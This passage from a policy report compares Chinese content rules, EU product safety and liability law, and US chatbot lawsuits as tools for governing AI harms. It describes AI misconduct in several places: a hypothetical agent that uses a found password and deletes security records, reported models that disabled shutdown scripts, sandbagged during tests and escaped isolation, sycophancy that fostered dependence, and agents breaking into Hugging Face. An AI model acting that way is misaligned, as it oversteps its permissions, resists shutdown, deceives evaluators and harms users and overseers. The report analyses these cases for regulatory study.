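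A missing label is also about the easiest violation to find, because an inspector only has to look at the post. Other checks need specialists. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on a state broadcaster's website, cites Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's own data and technology centre, who said in September 2026 that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for how well guardrails work. The standard already asks companies to deal with backdoors, so part of the problem is that nobody routinely checks whether they have. CSET's translators thought it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts of the standard were, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

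### What reaches the regulator

The standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides text, images, sound, video or other generated content "to the public". This definition answers most of the five questions from the previous section. A company's duty starts when it offers the service, harm means one of the 31 risks, and the evidence is sampled answers, test records, labels and complaints.

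Treating AI as content works well for published output. Regulators can question the chatbot themselves, so they don't have to rely on the company's honesty. Users have a complaints channel. The provider is responsible for the content even if it was unintended, so officials can order a correction without first working out why the model produced it.

The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for a year without filing anything under these rules. If it later releases a version, the assessment covers that version's answers and the data behind them, but not what the model did during that year.

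Harmful actions that publish nothing are also hard to catch. Suppose the company lets the chatbot operate computers, and a customer asks it to speed up a slow database. The chatbot finds an administrator's password in an old file, logs in with it, deletes security records that were taking up space and replies that the database now runs faster. The reply is true and contains none of the 31 risks. The test would have missed the problem because assessors check only the chatbot's answers, not what it does on the server. The duty to report illegal content wouldn't apply either. If the damage were large enough, general cybersecurity rules might apply, but they would treat it as a network incident, and nobody might ever ask why the model behaved that way.

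The standard does include some ordinary security requirements. Providers must audit the software components they use, inspect models for backdoors and keep the training system separate from the one that serves customers. Services for critical infrastructure or automatic control need protection that matches the risk. An inspector could use these provisions to ask about more than the text a model produces, but only if the company offers a service.

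### The case for treating AI as media

Some scholars think media law is the right starting point for generative AI and other governments have gone wrong by neglecting it. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) argued that chatbots are the next step after search engines and social media. All three use algorithms to decide what people read, depend on huge amounts of data and leave control with a few global companies. All three also let people bypass the editors and local institutions that used to vet information, and personalised answers may shut each user into their own echo chamber.

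Abiri thinks regulation should aim for media institutions that people trust and that deserve that trust. Chatbot companies fall short partly because they earn money from attention and are remote from the communities they serve. Laws built around measurable risks, such as the EU's AI Act and a since-revoked 2023 US executive order, change neither. Abiri would rather adapt ideas from the debate over social media, including changes to platforms' immunity from lawsuits, more competition, a duty of loyalty to users in handling their data, and a role for local groups in deciding what is acceptable. He considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, better suited to these purposes than the AI Act.

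The argument is strong for the way most people use chatbots. China Daily reported a finding from the China Internet Network Information Center that about 76 percent of internet users who use AI do so mainly to ask questions. A chatbot that answers hundreds of millions of people has obvious power over what they believe, and a regulator who counted only injuries would miss that power.

Abiri's argument is weakest where it claims that generative AI is an evolution of existing media, which is true of answers but much less true of actions. A search engine can lead someone to a page about breaking into a server, but it doesn't break in itself. Abiri also conceded that risk regulation "excels at preventing crises" in areas like national security and public health, so the argument supports adding media law to other rules rather than replacing them.

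China is only a partial test of his proposal. He wants institutions that communities trust, whereas the Chinese standard puts incitement to subvert state power at the top of its list and lets the state decide what that means. We therefore can't judge his hopes for public debate by the results of a censorship system. But the Chinese rules show what evidence a media regulator collects, and very little of it is about dangerous capabilities. Content rules can also become as numerical as any risk regulation, and a score of 93 percent on a question bank is almost no evidence of whether the public should trust the company.

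The AI Act contains some media law of its own. Article 50 requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, sound and video. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it, as must those who publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks. The current consolidated text shows which date applies to those older systems.

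Article 50 is narrower than the Chinese rules because it deals with disclosure. A properly labelled fake video of a bank run would satisfy it, although other laws might still apply. In China, a label doesn't excuse illegal content. Regulators can't use either set of labels to learn about a model whose output hasn't been published.

### Loss of control enters the guidance

The CAC and its experts have said a good deal about AI escaping human control, which suggests that content rules did not limit what Chinese officials could think about. TC260, the standards committee behind the chatbot test, released the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), from a European standards office in China, reproduced the committee's own English text. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping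 human control* (2026), a Reuters report, summarised the passage on loss of control, in which the committee could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

Version 2.0, in September 2025, added the possibility that an AI's intelligence would leap suddenly before it began to acquire resources. It also made preventing loss of control a governing principle. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) noted that the committee's framework recognised both weapons misuse and loss of control and called for consensus guidelines on catastrophic risks.

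A commentary on the CAC's website went further, describing the framework's purpose as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily. Its author was Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. A Wang Yingchun is also listed among the main drafters of the chatbot standard. If this is the same person, he helped write a test about defamation and socialist values but also worried about human extinction, so treating AI as content had not narrowed his thinking much.

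In May 2026 the CAC and other authorities issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The Straits Times, developers are supposed to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside more familiar ones such as poisoned data.

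Version 3.0 of the framework, released on 14 September 2026, is much more concrete. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that a model trying to complete a task may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, and others that noticed they were being tested, deliberately did worse and concealed it. Others broke out of isolation and into real outside systems while trying to raise their test scores. The preface adds that AI could improve itself faster than people can predict or control. The framework covers the fifth test risk, a model that deceives or works around its developer, almost exactly.

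None of the framework's three versions is binding. Sheehan and Singer made this point about version 2.0 in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but suggested that it could preview later standards and possibly regulations. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said that version 3.0 is not mandatory either, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee AI products. It is less clear whether the agent guidelines are binding. The Straits Times used the word "require", but Chinese guidelines of this kind usually carry no penalties of their own, so officials who wanted to punish a company would have to rely on another law.

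| Text | Date | Status | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis rules | In force January 2023 | Binding | Not mentioned |
| Interim Measures | In force August 2023 | Binding | Not mentioned |
| Labelling rules | In force September 2025 | Binding | Not mentioned |
| Chatbot standard | In effect November 2025 | Recommended, but supports a compulsory filing | Not mentioned |
| Framework 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Advice | A future scenario, then a principle, then observed behaviour as well |
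| Agent guidelines | May 2026 | Official guidance | A listed security risk |

The gap between the binding and advisory texts is probably deliberate. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interpreted the yearly framework as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy through the standards committee. Official concern is also weaker than the framework's language might suggest. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The newsletter also found that a revision of China's Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but created no new duties for developers.

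TC260 attributes the framework's shutdown, deception and break-out cases to industry reports. The chatbot filings would not have revealed them, because companies don't have to test for such behaviour or report it there. Chinese experts learned about the risk from what others had published, much of it presumably foreign. However, if a Chinese developer found the same behaviour in an unreleased model and didn't disclose it, the content rules would give the CAC no way to know.

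This could change fairly quickly. The chatbot standard grew out of a technical document from February 2024, which CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* described as setting very specific procedures for data and output. The national standard took effect about 20 months later. The agent guidelines or parts of Framework 3.0 could take the same route, and a senior Chinese diplomat said in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. A standard for agents would help most if it required inspectors to watch what an agent does in a test environment, because inspectors who only marked its answers would still miss the deleted security records.

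### The six test risks under China's rules

China's rules cover harmful or false output most strongly. Officials can find it, trace it to a provider and order its removal, but the same powers also apply to political dissent.

China's rules partly cover injury to users. The standard counts danger to someone's physical or mental health as a risk, and services open to minors must let guardians limit how long a child uses them. China has also banned AI partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. An adult who depends on a chatbot that never says anything objectionable would be harder to protect with these tests.

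The rules only weakly cover AI help with a weapon or a major cyberattack, because they treat that help as prohibited content and don't require anyone to measure whether a model can provide it. Providers have some binding and some recommended security duties that apply to model theft, but the explicit warning about stolen weights is in Framework 3.0, which is advisory.

Only the advisory texts cover models that deceive their developers, and TC260 describes this risk well. Loss of control of an unreleased model has the weakest coverage. The framework's warnings apply in principle, but the Interim Measures exempt the developer until it offers something to the public.

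## AI as a product: European safety and liability law

The EU regulates AI in sensitive uses much as it regulates toys, lifts and medical devices. Its AI Act of 2024 also bans some practices, requires labels on synthetic content and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, but its longest set of duties copies product-safety law. A company that wants to sell a system for hiring or policing must check beforehand that the system meets legal requirements, and authorities can later pull it from sale. A second law, on product liability, determines who pays when a defective product hurts someone.

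### The path of an ordinary product

The manufacturer of a talking doll, for example, decides that the doll is for children under three, and this intended purpose brings in stricter rules on small parts. In the conformity assessment, the manufacturer checks the doll against the legal requirements, usually by following a technical standard, or pays an outside body to check it. The manufacturer then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the box and places the doll on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. From then on, market-surveillance authorities can take samples from shops and order a recall.

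The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems follow the same path, and each step rests on an assumption that is fairly safe for dolls.

| Step | In the AI Act | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | A "provider" develops the system or sells it under its own name | One company knows the whole product |
| Intended purpose | The purpose stated by the provider decides whether the system is high-risk | Somebody can list the uses in advance |
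| Conformity assessment | The provider, or sometimes an outside body, checks the system | It will behave in use as it did in the test |
| Placing on the market | Most duties have to be met by the first supply or first use | Little can go wrong earlier |
| Market surveillance | Authorities investigate and order corrections or recalls | Defects become visible, and the product can be taken back |

### A hiring tool, step by step

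Suppose a company sells a program that scores job applicants out of 100 based on their applications, and a recruiter looks at the scores and decides whom to interview. The steps below follow the AI Act as amended in July 2026 by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The company first has to work out whether its program is high-risk. A system can qualify because it is a safety component of a product such as a lift, or because it has a use listed in the Act, such as recruitment. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification depends on the intended purpose the provider specifies.

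Having a human make the final decision doesn't by itself keep the company's program from being high-risk under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Mondaq's *Commission draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* explained that a human's involvement can't change what a system is for. Purely preparatory work, such as sorting documents, is exempt, but ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* noted that this exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. Scoring applicants almost certainly counts as profiling, so the program is high-risk.

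The company must then manage the program's risks, examine its training data, build in logs and human oversight, and make it accurate and secure enough. Suppose it runs the program on old applications and finds that 20 percent of men get a high score but only 12 percent of women with similar experience. The engineers trace the difference to a penalty for career breaks and remove it, which changes the figures to 19 percent of men and 17 percent of women. The Act doesn't set a pass mark for the remaining gap, unlike the Chinese chatbot standard, which has a pass mark of 90 percent. The company therefore has to rely on technical standards, which are late, and on its own judgment.

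It may also want to check for a gap between ethnic groups. The European Union's amended rules let it use data on ethnicity for this purpose if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work, but it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as those for remote identification, can require an outside assessor. The hiring company therefore assesses its own program, signs the declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the program in an EU database. It must also write technical documentation clear enough for an authority to judge whether the program complies. The company normally shares this documentation only on request. An equality body that suspects discrimination can request it through the market-surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the company where necessary.

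After the launch, the company has to collect information on how the program performs and report serious incidents, which include some violations of fundamental rights. Employers who use it must have a competent person oversee it. If the program breaks the rules, a national authority can order a correction or withdraw it from sale. When one company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office usually takes over this role. It can inspect the premises, demand access to the system and order the company to keep its data.

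### Later deadlines and a grace period

The hiring company doesn't have to do any of this yet. The European Union postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The main dates are now as follows.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems on the list of uses, including hiring | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |
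| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Machine-readable marks from generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

A grace period could delay the effect further. If the company lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements until it changes the design significantly. Most software changes often, so the exemption may not last long, but the rule gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid large improvements.

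### Can a safety check protect rights?

The small-parts test prevents choking. An applicant whom the hiring program unfairly rejects suffers no physical injury, but she loses a fair chance at a job. Legal scholars disagree about how well product law can protect that kind of interest.

Critics say that applying fundamental rights takes legal and political judgment, unlike setting engineering tolerances. Experts can agree on how much force a doll's eye must withstand, but they can't settle on technical grounds alone whether a gap of two percentage points between men and women is acceptable. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) warned that private standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making. It also objected that the draft gave people affected by AI no way to complain. The final Act added a right to complain to an authority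 and, for some decisions, a right to an explanation. Still, the customer for a hiring program is the employer, and a rejected applicant may never learn that the program scored her.

Other scholars see the risk-based approach as a legitimate way to protect rights. Giovanni De Gregorio and Pietro Dunn argued in *The European Risk-Based Approaches* (2022) that the AI Act, the EU's data-protection law and its law on online platforms are all meant to balance innovation against rights, though by different methods. There is also a practical argument for checks before sale, because discrimination law usually depends on a victim who notices the problem and sues, and a rejected applicant can't see anyone else's score. A test on old applications can reveal a gap in scores before anyone loses a job over it. The AI Act also leaves equality and data-protection law in force, so product rules aren't the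 only protection.

The hiring example supports part of each argument. Product rules are good at producing evidence of unequal treatment, which discrimination cases often lack, but they give little help in deciding how much inequality the law should tolerate. The company assesses itself, so the evidence is useful only if somebody asks for the file. Both arguments also concern systems with a known use, which many AI systems don't have.

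### No single purpose

An employer with 40 staff might paste 200 applications into the general-purpose chatbot from the first section and ask for the ten best. The chatbot then performs the same task as the hiring program, but its developer may never have assessed it for hiring.

The European Commission's draft guidelines try to deal with this. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) interpreted them as presuming that a widely marketed multi-purpose system has high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly and consistently excludes them. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service may not be enough if the company's advertising suggests using the chatbot for it. This closes a loophole, but a developer can still exclude every listed use in all its documents without making the chatbot any less able to rank applicants.

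If the exclusion is valid and the employer uses the chatbot for hiring anyway, the employer can become the provider and take on the original developer's duties. The developer would normally have to supply documentation, explain known failures and give technical access. Under the European Union's amended rules, however, it doesn't have to do this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so a small employer could end up responsible for assessing a model it can't inspect.

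Dangerous abilities are even harder to fit into this scheme. Schwab and colleagues pointed out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and passes them to every system built on it, so they aren't visible from any single application. The chatbot could pass an assessment for every use on the list without anyone having tested whether it can break into a hospital network. According to the scholarly note *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the Act's first draft left out general-purpose models. Their separate chapter was added late to a law designed around uses.

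### Behaviour that changes with instructions

The doll does more or less the same thing every day, but a new instruction can give an AI agent a different job. An employer might tell an agent to schedule interviews one day and, the next, to drop candidates who seem unlikely to stay long. The agent would then have moved from office work to selecting staff without any change to its software.

Product law generally requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines this as a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. It is unclear whether a user's ordinary instruction could count as such a change. If so, users would repeatedly trigger new assessments; otherwise, the original assessment would have to cover a practically unlimited range of instructions.

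An agent can also cause harm unrelated to its purpose. A hiring agent might log in with a password it had found, as the chatbot in the Chinese example did, and an assessment focused on whether its scores were fair would miss this. A thorough assessor should catch it, because the European Union lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk rules address, together with bias, inaccuracy, attacks and lack of transparency. Inspectors therefore have a stronger basis for examining such behaviour than they have under China's content rules, but only when the system is high-risk. A general office assistant that had the same access and behaved the same way might fall outside these rules.

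Recall also has limits. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can switch it off for everyone, which is faster than collecting a physical product from shops. But if the company has published the model's weights, it can't retrieve the copies that others have downloaded.

### Harm before any sale

The Act covers "putting into service" as well as placing on the market. Putting into service includes supply for a company's own use in the EU for the intended purpose (SpringLex, 2024, an online copy of the law). A Paris company that scores its own job applicants with a program it built itself is therefore covered, even if it never sells the program.

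The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before anyone places a system on the EU market or puts it into service there, although separate rules apply to tests in real-world conditions. A Californian developer that uses a new model only in its own offices does neither. Even inside the EU, writing code and running experiments aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

A new ban in the Omnibus shows how closely EU law ties duties to putting a product on the market. From 2 December 2026, companies may not market systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or systems that foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards. According to the preamble, however, the ban shouldn't stop companies from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate images, so a company can lawfully keep the same model in a laboratory without those safeguards.

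For sexual images, waiting until release to regulate is defensible because most of the harm comes from use, but autonomous agents can cause harm before release. Schwab and colleagues noted that in July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute and two leading developers reported agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A regulator who waited until these agents were sold would have been too late to prevent them.

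### Who pays when a product causes harm

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. The new directive covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. Victims must prove that a defective product caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A company that puts its own brand on an AI agent counts as a manufacturer even if another firm built it.

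The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), as corrected in May, applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. National governments have to write the new rules into their own law. Chatbots on sale before that date start under the old rules, but a large enough software update can count as a new product.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public has a right to expect or than the law requires. Courts consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, and the special needs of users such as children. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that a chatbot makes mistakes won't by itself protect its developer. Contracts can't exclude liability either.

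The directive covers only certain kinds of damage. Suppose a woman lets an AI agent run her home and her translation business. The agent turns off the heating in January, and her elderly father is hospitalised with hypothermia. It also deletes her family photographs and client files, sends her medical records to a stranger and puts her savings into a worthless investment.

The directive covers the father's injury if the agent was defective, even though he never bought or used the agent. It also covers the cost of recovering the photographs. It excludes the client files, because they are data used for professional purposes, as well as the privacy breach and the lost savings. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reported that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive wouldn't change that. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, which matters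 for people who become dependent on chatbots. Because it doesn't cover discrimination, the rejected job applicant would need to rely on equality law or another route.

The father has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If his claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The AI Act could supply such rules, but its high-risk requirements don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the father only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and he doesn't have to explain how the model works inside. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

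### Unexpected behaviour and the limits of liability

The preamble to the European Union's Product Liability Directive comes close to addressing misalignment by stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. But a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. National governments may remove this defence for some types of product.

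How much the defence protects an AI company will depend on what counts as discovering a defect. The legal standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a company could hardly claim that deception was undiscoverable when researchers have already published examples of it. It might still argue that, although the general danger was known, no existing test could have found the defect in this particular model. If courts accepted that argument, weak testing methods would protect developers from liability.

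The directive also draws a line between product and content that is hard to apply to chatbots. It counts software as a product but excludes information, including the content of e-books and media files. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of medicine, its developer can argue that the harm came from information, and the victim's family can reply that it came from software that worked badly. The family's argument is good, since the chatbot composed the answer itself, but the directive doesn't clearly settle the question. Whether the family receives compensation could depend on whether a court treats the answer as content or as the output of a faulty product.

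Manufacturers aren't liable if they prove that they neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. That defence could apply to an agent that attacks somebody's computer during testing, though the developer's own commercial use of the agent in the EU might count as putting it into service. According to the preamble, manufacturers also shouldn't be liable if somebody else caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. A developer whose unreleased model was stolen could presumably use this defence against claims by the thief's victims, even if the developer's security had been poor.

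The European Commission proposed a companion law that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by careless development or use of AI, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, described renewed calls for legislation after incidents with agents, some of which happened during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that members of the European Parliament were split. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison fits the agent that switched off the heating, but a model in testing can harm outsiders before it reaches the market.

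### The six test risks under European product law

European product law covers injury to users better than other harms, mainly because victims can claim compensation afterwards. A companion chatbot isn't on the high-risk list, so it may reach the market without an assessment under these rules.

European safety and liability law covers only some harmful or false output. The AI Act requires labels, and its ban on some systems that make sexual images applies from December 2026. But if a chatbot falsely calls someone a criminal, that person would usually have to rely on other laws.

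Helping with a weapon or a major cyberattack isn't a listed use. People injured as a result could sue under the liability directive even if they had never used the model, but they would have to show that the model was defective because it gave that help. Model theft alone injures nobody. The security requirements for high-risk systems address it to some extent, but they focus on keeping a system working safely.

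A model that deceives its developer could fail a high-risk assessment for unpredictable behaviour, or pass it by behaving well during the tests. Loss of control of an unreleased model is almost entirely outside these rules, especially if the developer keeps the model outside the EU.

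## AI as a product: chatbot lawsuits and consumer protection in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so people who say a chatbot harmed them mostly go to court under product liability law, which also covers faulty ladders and badly labelled medicines. State attorneys general have also sued, largely under laws against deceiving consumers. These suits don't require anyone to check a chatbot before release, but they can force a company to hand over internal documents afterwards.

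### Three ways to sue over a chatbot

Suppose a lonely man talks to the chatbot from the first section every night and comes to believe that his neighbours are poisoning him. The chatbot agrees, praises his insight and suggests that he hide the belief from his sister. He stops eating and ends up in hospital.

His lawyer could claim a design defect. Many states apply strict liability to such claims, so the man, like a claimant under the EU's directive, needn't prove that the company was careless. Courts use two main tests for an unsafe design. One is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under the other, courts weigh a design's dangers against its benefits, often by comparing it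 with a safer alternative. If engineers could have trained the chatbot to question delusions without making it worse at anything else, the man has a good case.

A failure-to-warn claim concerns dangers that the company knew or should have known about and didn't mention. A negligence claim concerns the company's conduct, such as how it tested the chatbot and responded to complaints. A company that cut testing short to meet a launch date could lose on negligence even if the design was hard to fault.

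All three claims can lead to discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. But the company will first try to get the case dismissed by arguing that a chatbot's words are speech. The First Amendment protects speech against many damages claims, and a publisher isn't normally liable when a reader copies a suicide in a novel. If the chatbot's answers have the same protection, the man's case could end before anyone outside the company sees how it trained the model.

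### Character.AI, from the first death to bankruptcy

Character.AI runs an app where people chat with invented or borrowed characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, soon after he turned 14, and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. According to Futurism, she alleged that the chatbots had abused him and led him to use the app obsessively.

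The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. In a passage quoted by AEI, a free-market think tank, they argued that judges had consistently rejected such claims against media and technology companies on First Amendment grounds. They also argued, according to the legal-education site Quimbee, that the app was a service rather than a product, which would exempt it from strict product liability.

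Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead on 21 May 2025. She was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", because the defendants hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech, Legal Newsline reported. She limited that holding to the current stage of the case and let the company defend its users' right to receive the chatbots' words, according to Value the Markets' *judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*.

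She ruled that the app was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in it, but not for "ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A missing age check clearly falls on the product side of that line, and a character's political opinions fall on the other. Training that rewards a chatbot for keeping people talking is harder to classify, because it is a design decision that takes effect only through what the chatbot says. The EU's liability directive leaves much the same question open.

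*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, called Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) said the ruling was mistaken. These critics have a point, since a reader's right to receive information doesn't obviously depend on who or what composed it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope.

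No higher court has ruled on the question in this case. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on confidential terms. Other judges can find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Lawsuits were probably not the main cause, though. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying 404 Media's account of the court papers, reported that computing cost the company $10 million a month in 2025, while total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

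Two days after the filing, a coalition of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to deal with unresolved safety and privacy issues, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported. The company had said it would keep operating while it tried to sell the business, according to CBS News.

### The cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their suit became the best known of a growing group. In February 2026, an order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought twelve cases together, over the Raines' objection, so that one judge could manage the evidence and shared legal questions. The cases are still pending. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more people sued in October and that their lawyers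 expect those suits to join the rest.

Some of the victims never used the chatbot. A widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting, saying it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow also argues that free speech doesn't protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The litigation will test how far a seller's duty extends beyond its customers, which matters for any misuse of AI that causes wider harm.

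Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026; Florida had sued in June. The eight states' main claim is deception. Bernard and Hendrix explained that the states accuse OpenAI of promising safety while its products gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. Texas has also sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. A deception claim avoids part of the dispute over whether a chatbot's output is a product or speech, because it concerns what OpenAI told its customers rather than what the chatbot told them.

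### Official inquiries and companion laws

Legislators and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, have acted on companion chatbots as well.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry | Orders seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test companion chatbots and earn money from engagement | Orders issued September 2025; a study, with no penalties for what it finds |
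| New York companion law | Requires a response to signs of suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders that the companion isn't human | In force since November 2025 |
| California companion law (SB 243) | Requires similar safeguards, adds break reminders for minors and lets injured users sue | In force since January 2026; yearly reports to the state start in July 2027 |
| AI LEAD Act, a federal bill | Classifies AI systems as products and lets individuals and governments sue over defects | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; lapses unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027 |

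The FTC's inquiry may be the most revealing of these, because the agency can demand answers without waiting for an injury or suspecting a particular company. The companion chatbot laws mostly regulate what happens during a conversation. California's yearly reports, for instance, will count how often a company referred users to crisis services, but regulators will learn little from them about why a chatbot encouraged someone to self-harm.

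The federal bill would settle whether an AI system is a product or a service, but not the First Amendment question, because Congress can't remove constitutional protection by calling speech a product.

### Do the suits reveal misalignment?

A chatbot that learns to please people at the expense of their health has arguably learned the wrong aim. If so, an injury suit alleging a design defect could also expose misalignment. The complaints offer some support for this. In their petition to the San Francisco court, the ChatGPT plaintiffs blamed the chatbot's heightened sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree), its memory of intimate details, its humanlike displays of empathy and the way it prolonged conversations. The eight states likewise cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to make them dependent.

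A chatbot could become sycophantic in two ways. The company might design it to keep people talking longer, in which case the product does what its maker intended. Or the company might reward answers that people like, and the model learns to flatter more than anyone wanted. Only the second is clearly misalignment. The petition alleges the first, describing features "designed to" create dependency. Plaintiffs have good reason to prefer that account, because juries understand greed, and damages can be higher when wrongdoing is deliberate. Under strict liability, a court might never need to decide which account is true.

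The best public evidence for the second account came from OpenAI. In May 2025 it explained that an update had made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, too agreeable, partly because of a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The reward had weakened another signal that limited flattery. OpenAI published this explanation before the Raines sued, so their lawsuit did not prompt the disclosure. The update also can't explain Adam Raine's death, because he died two weeks before its release.

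Discovery has made little new evidence public. Character.AI settled before a trial could bring out internal documents, and the February order in the ChatGPT cases paused disputes over evidence until a new judge took charge. Garcia's (2025) written testimony to the Senate cited podcast interviews with one of Character.AI's founders. The suits have made training for approval a legal issue, but the public has yet to learn from them how it happened inside either company.

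California has also sued over an incident in which no user was injured. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also called the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with rights shared by a community. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office argued that the public shouldn't have to pay for protection against OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

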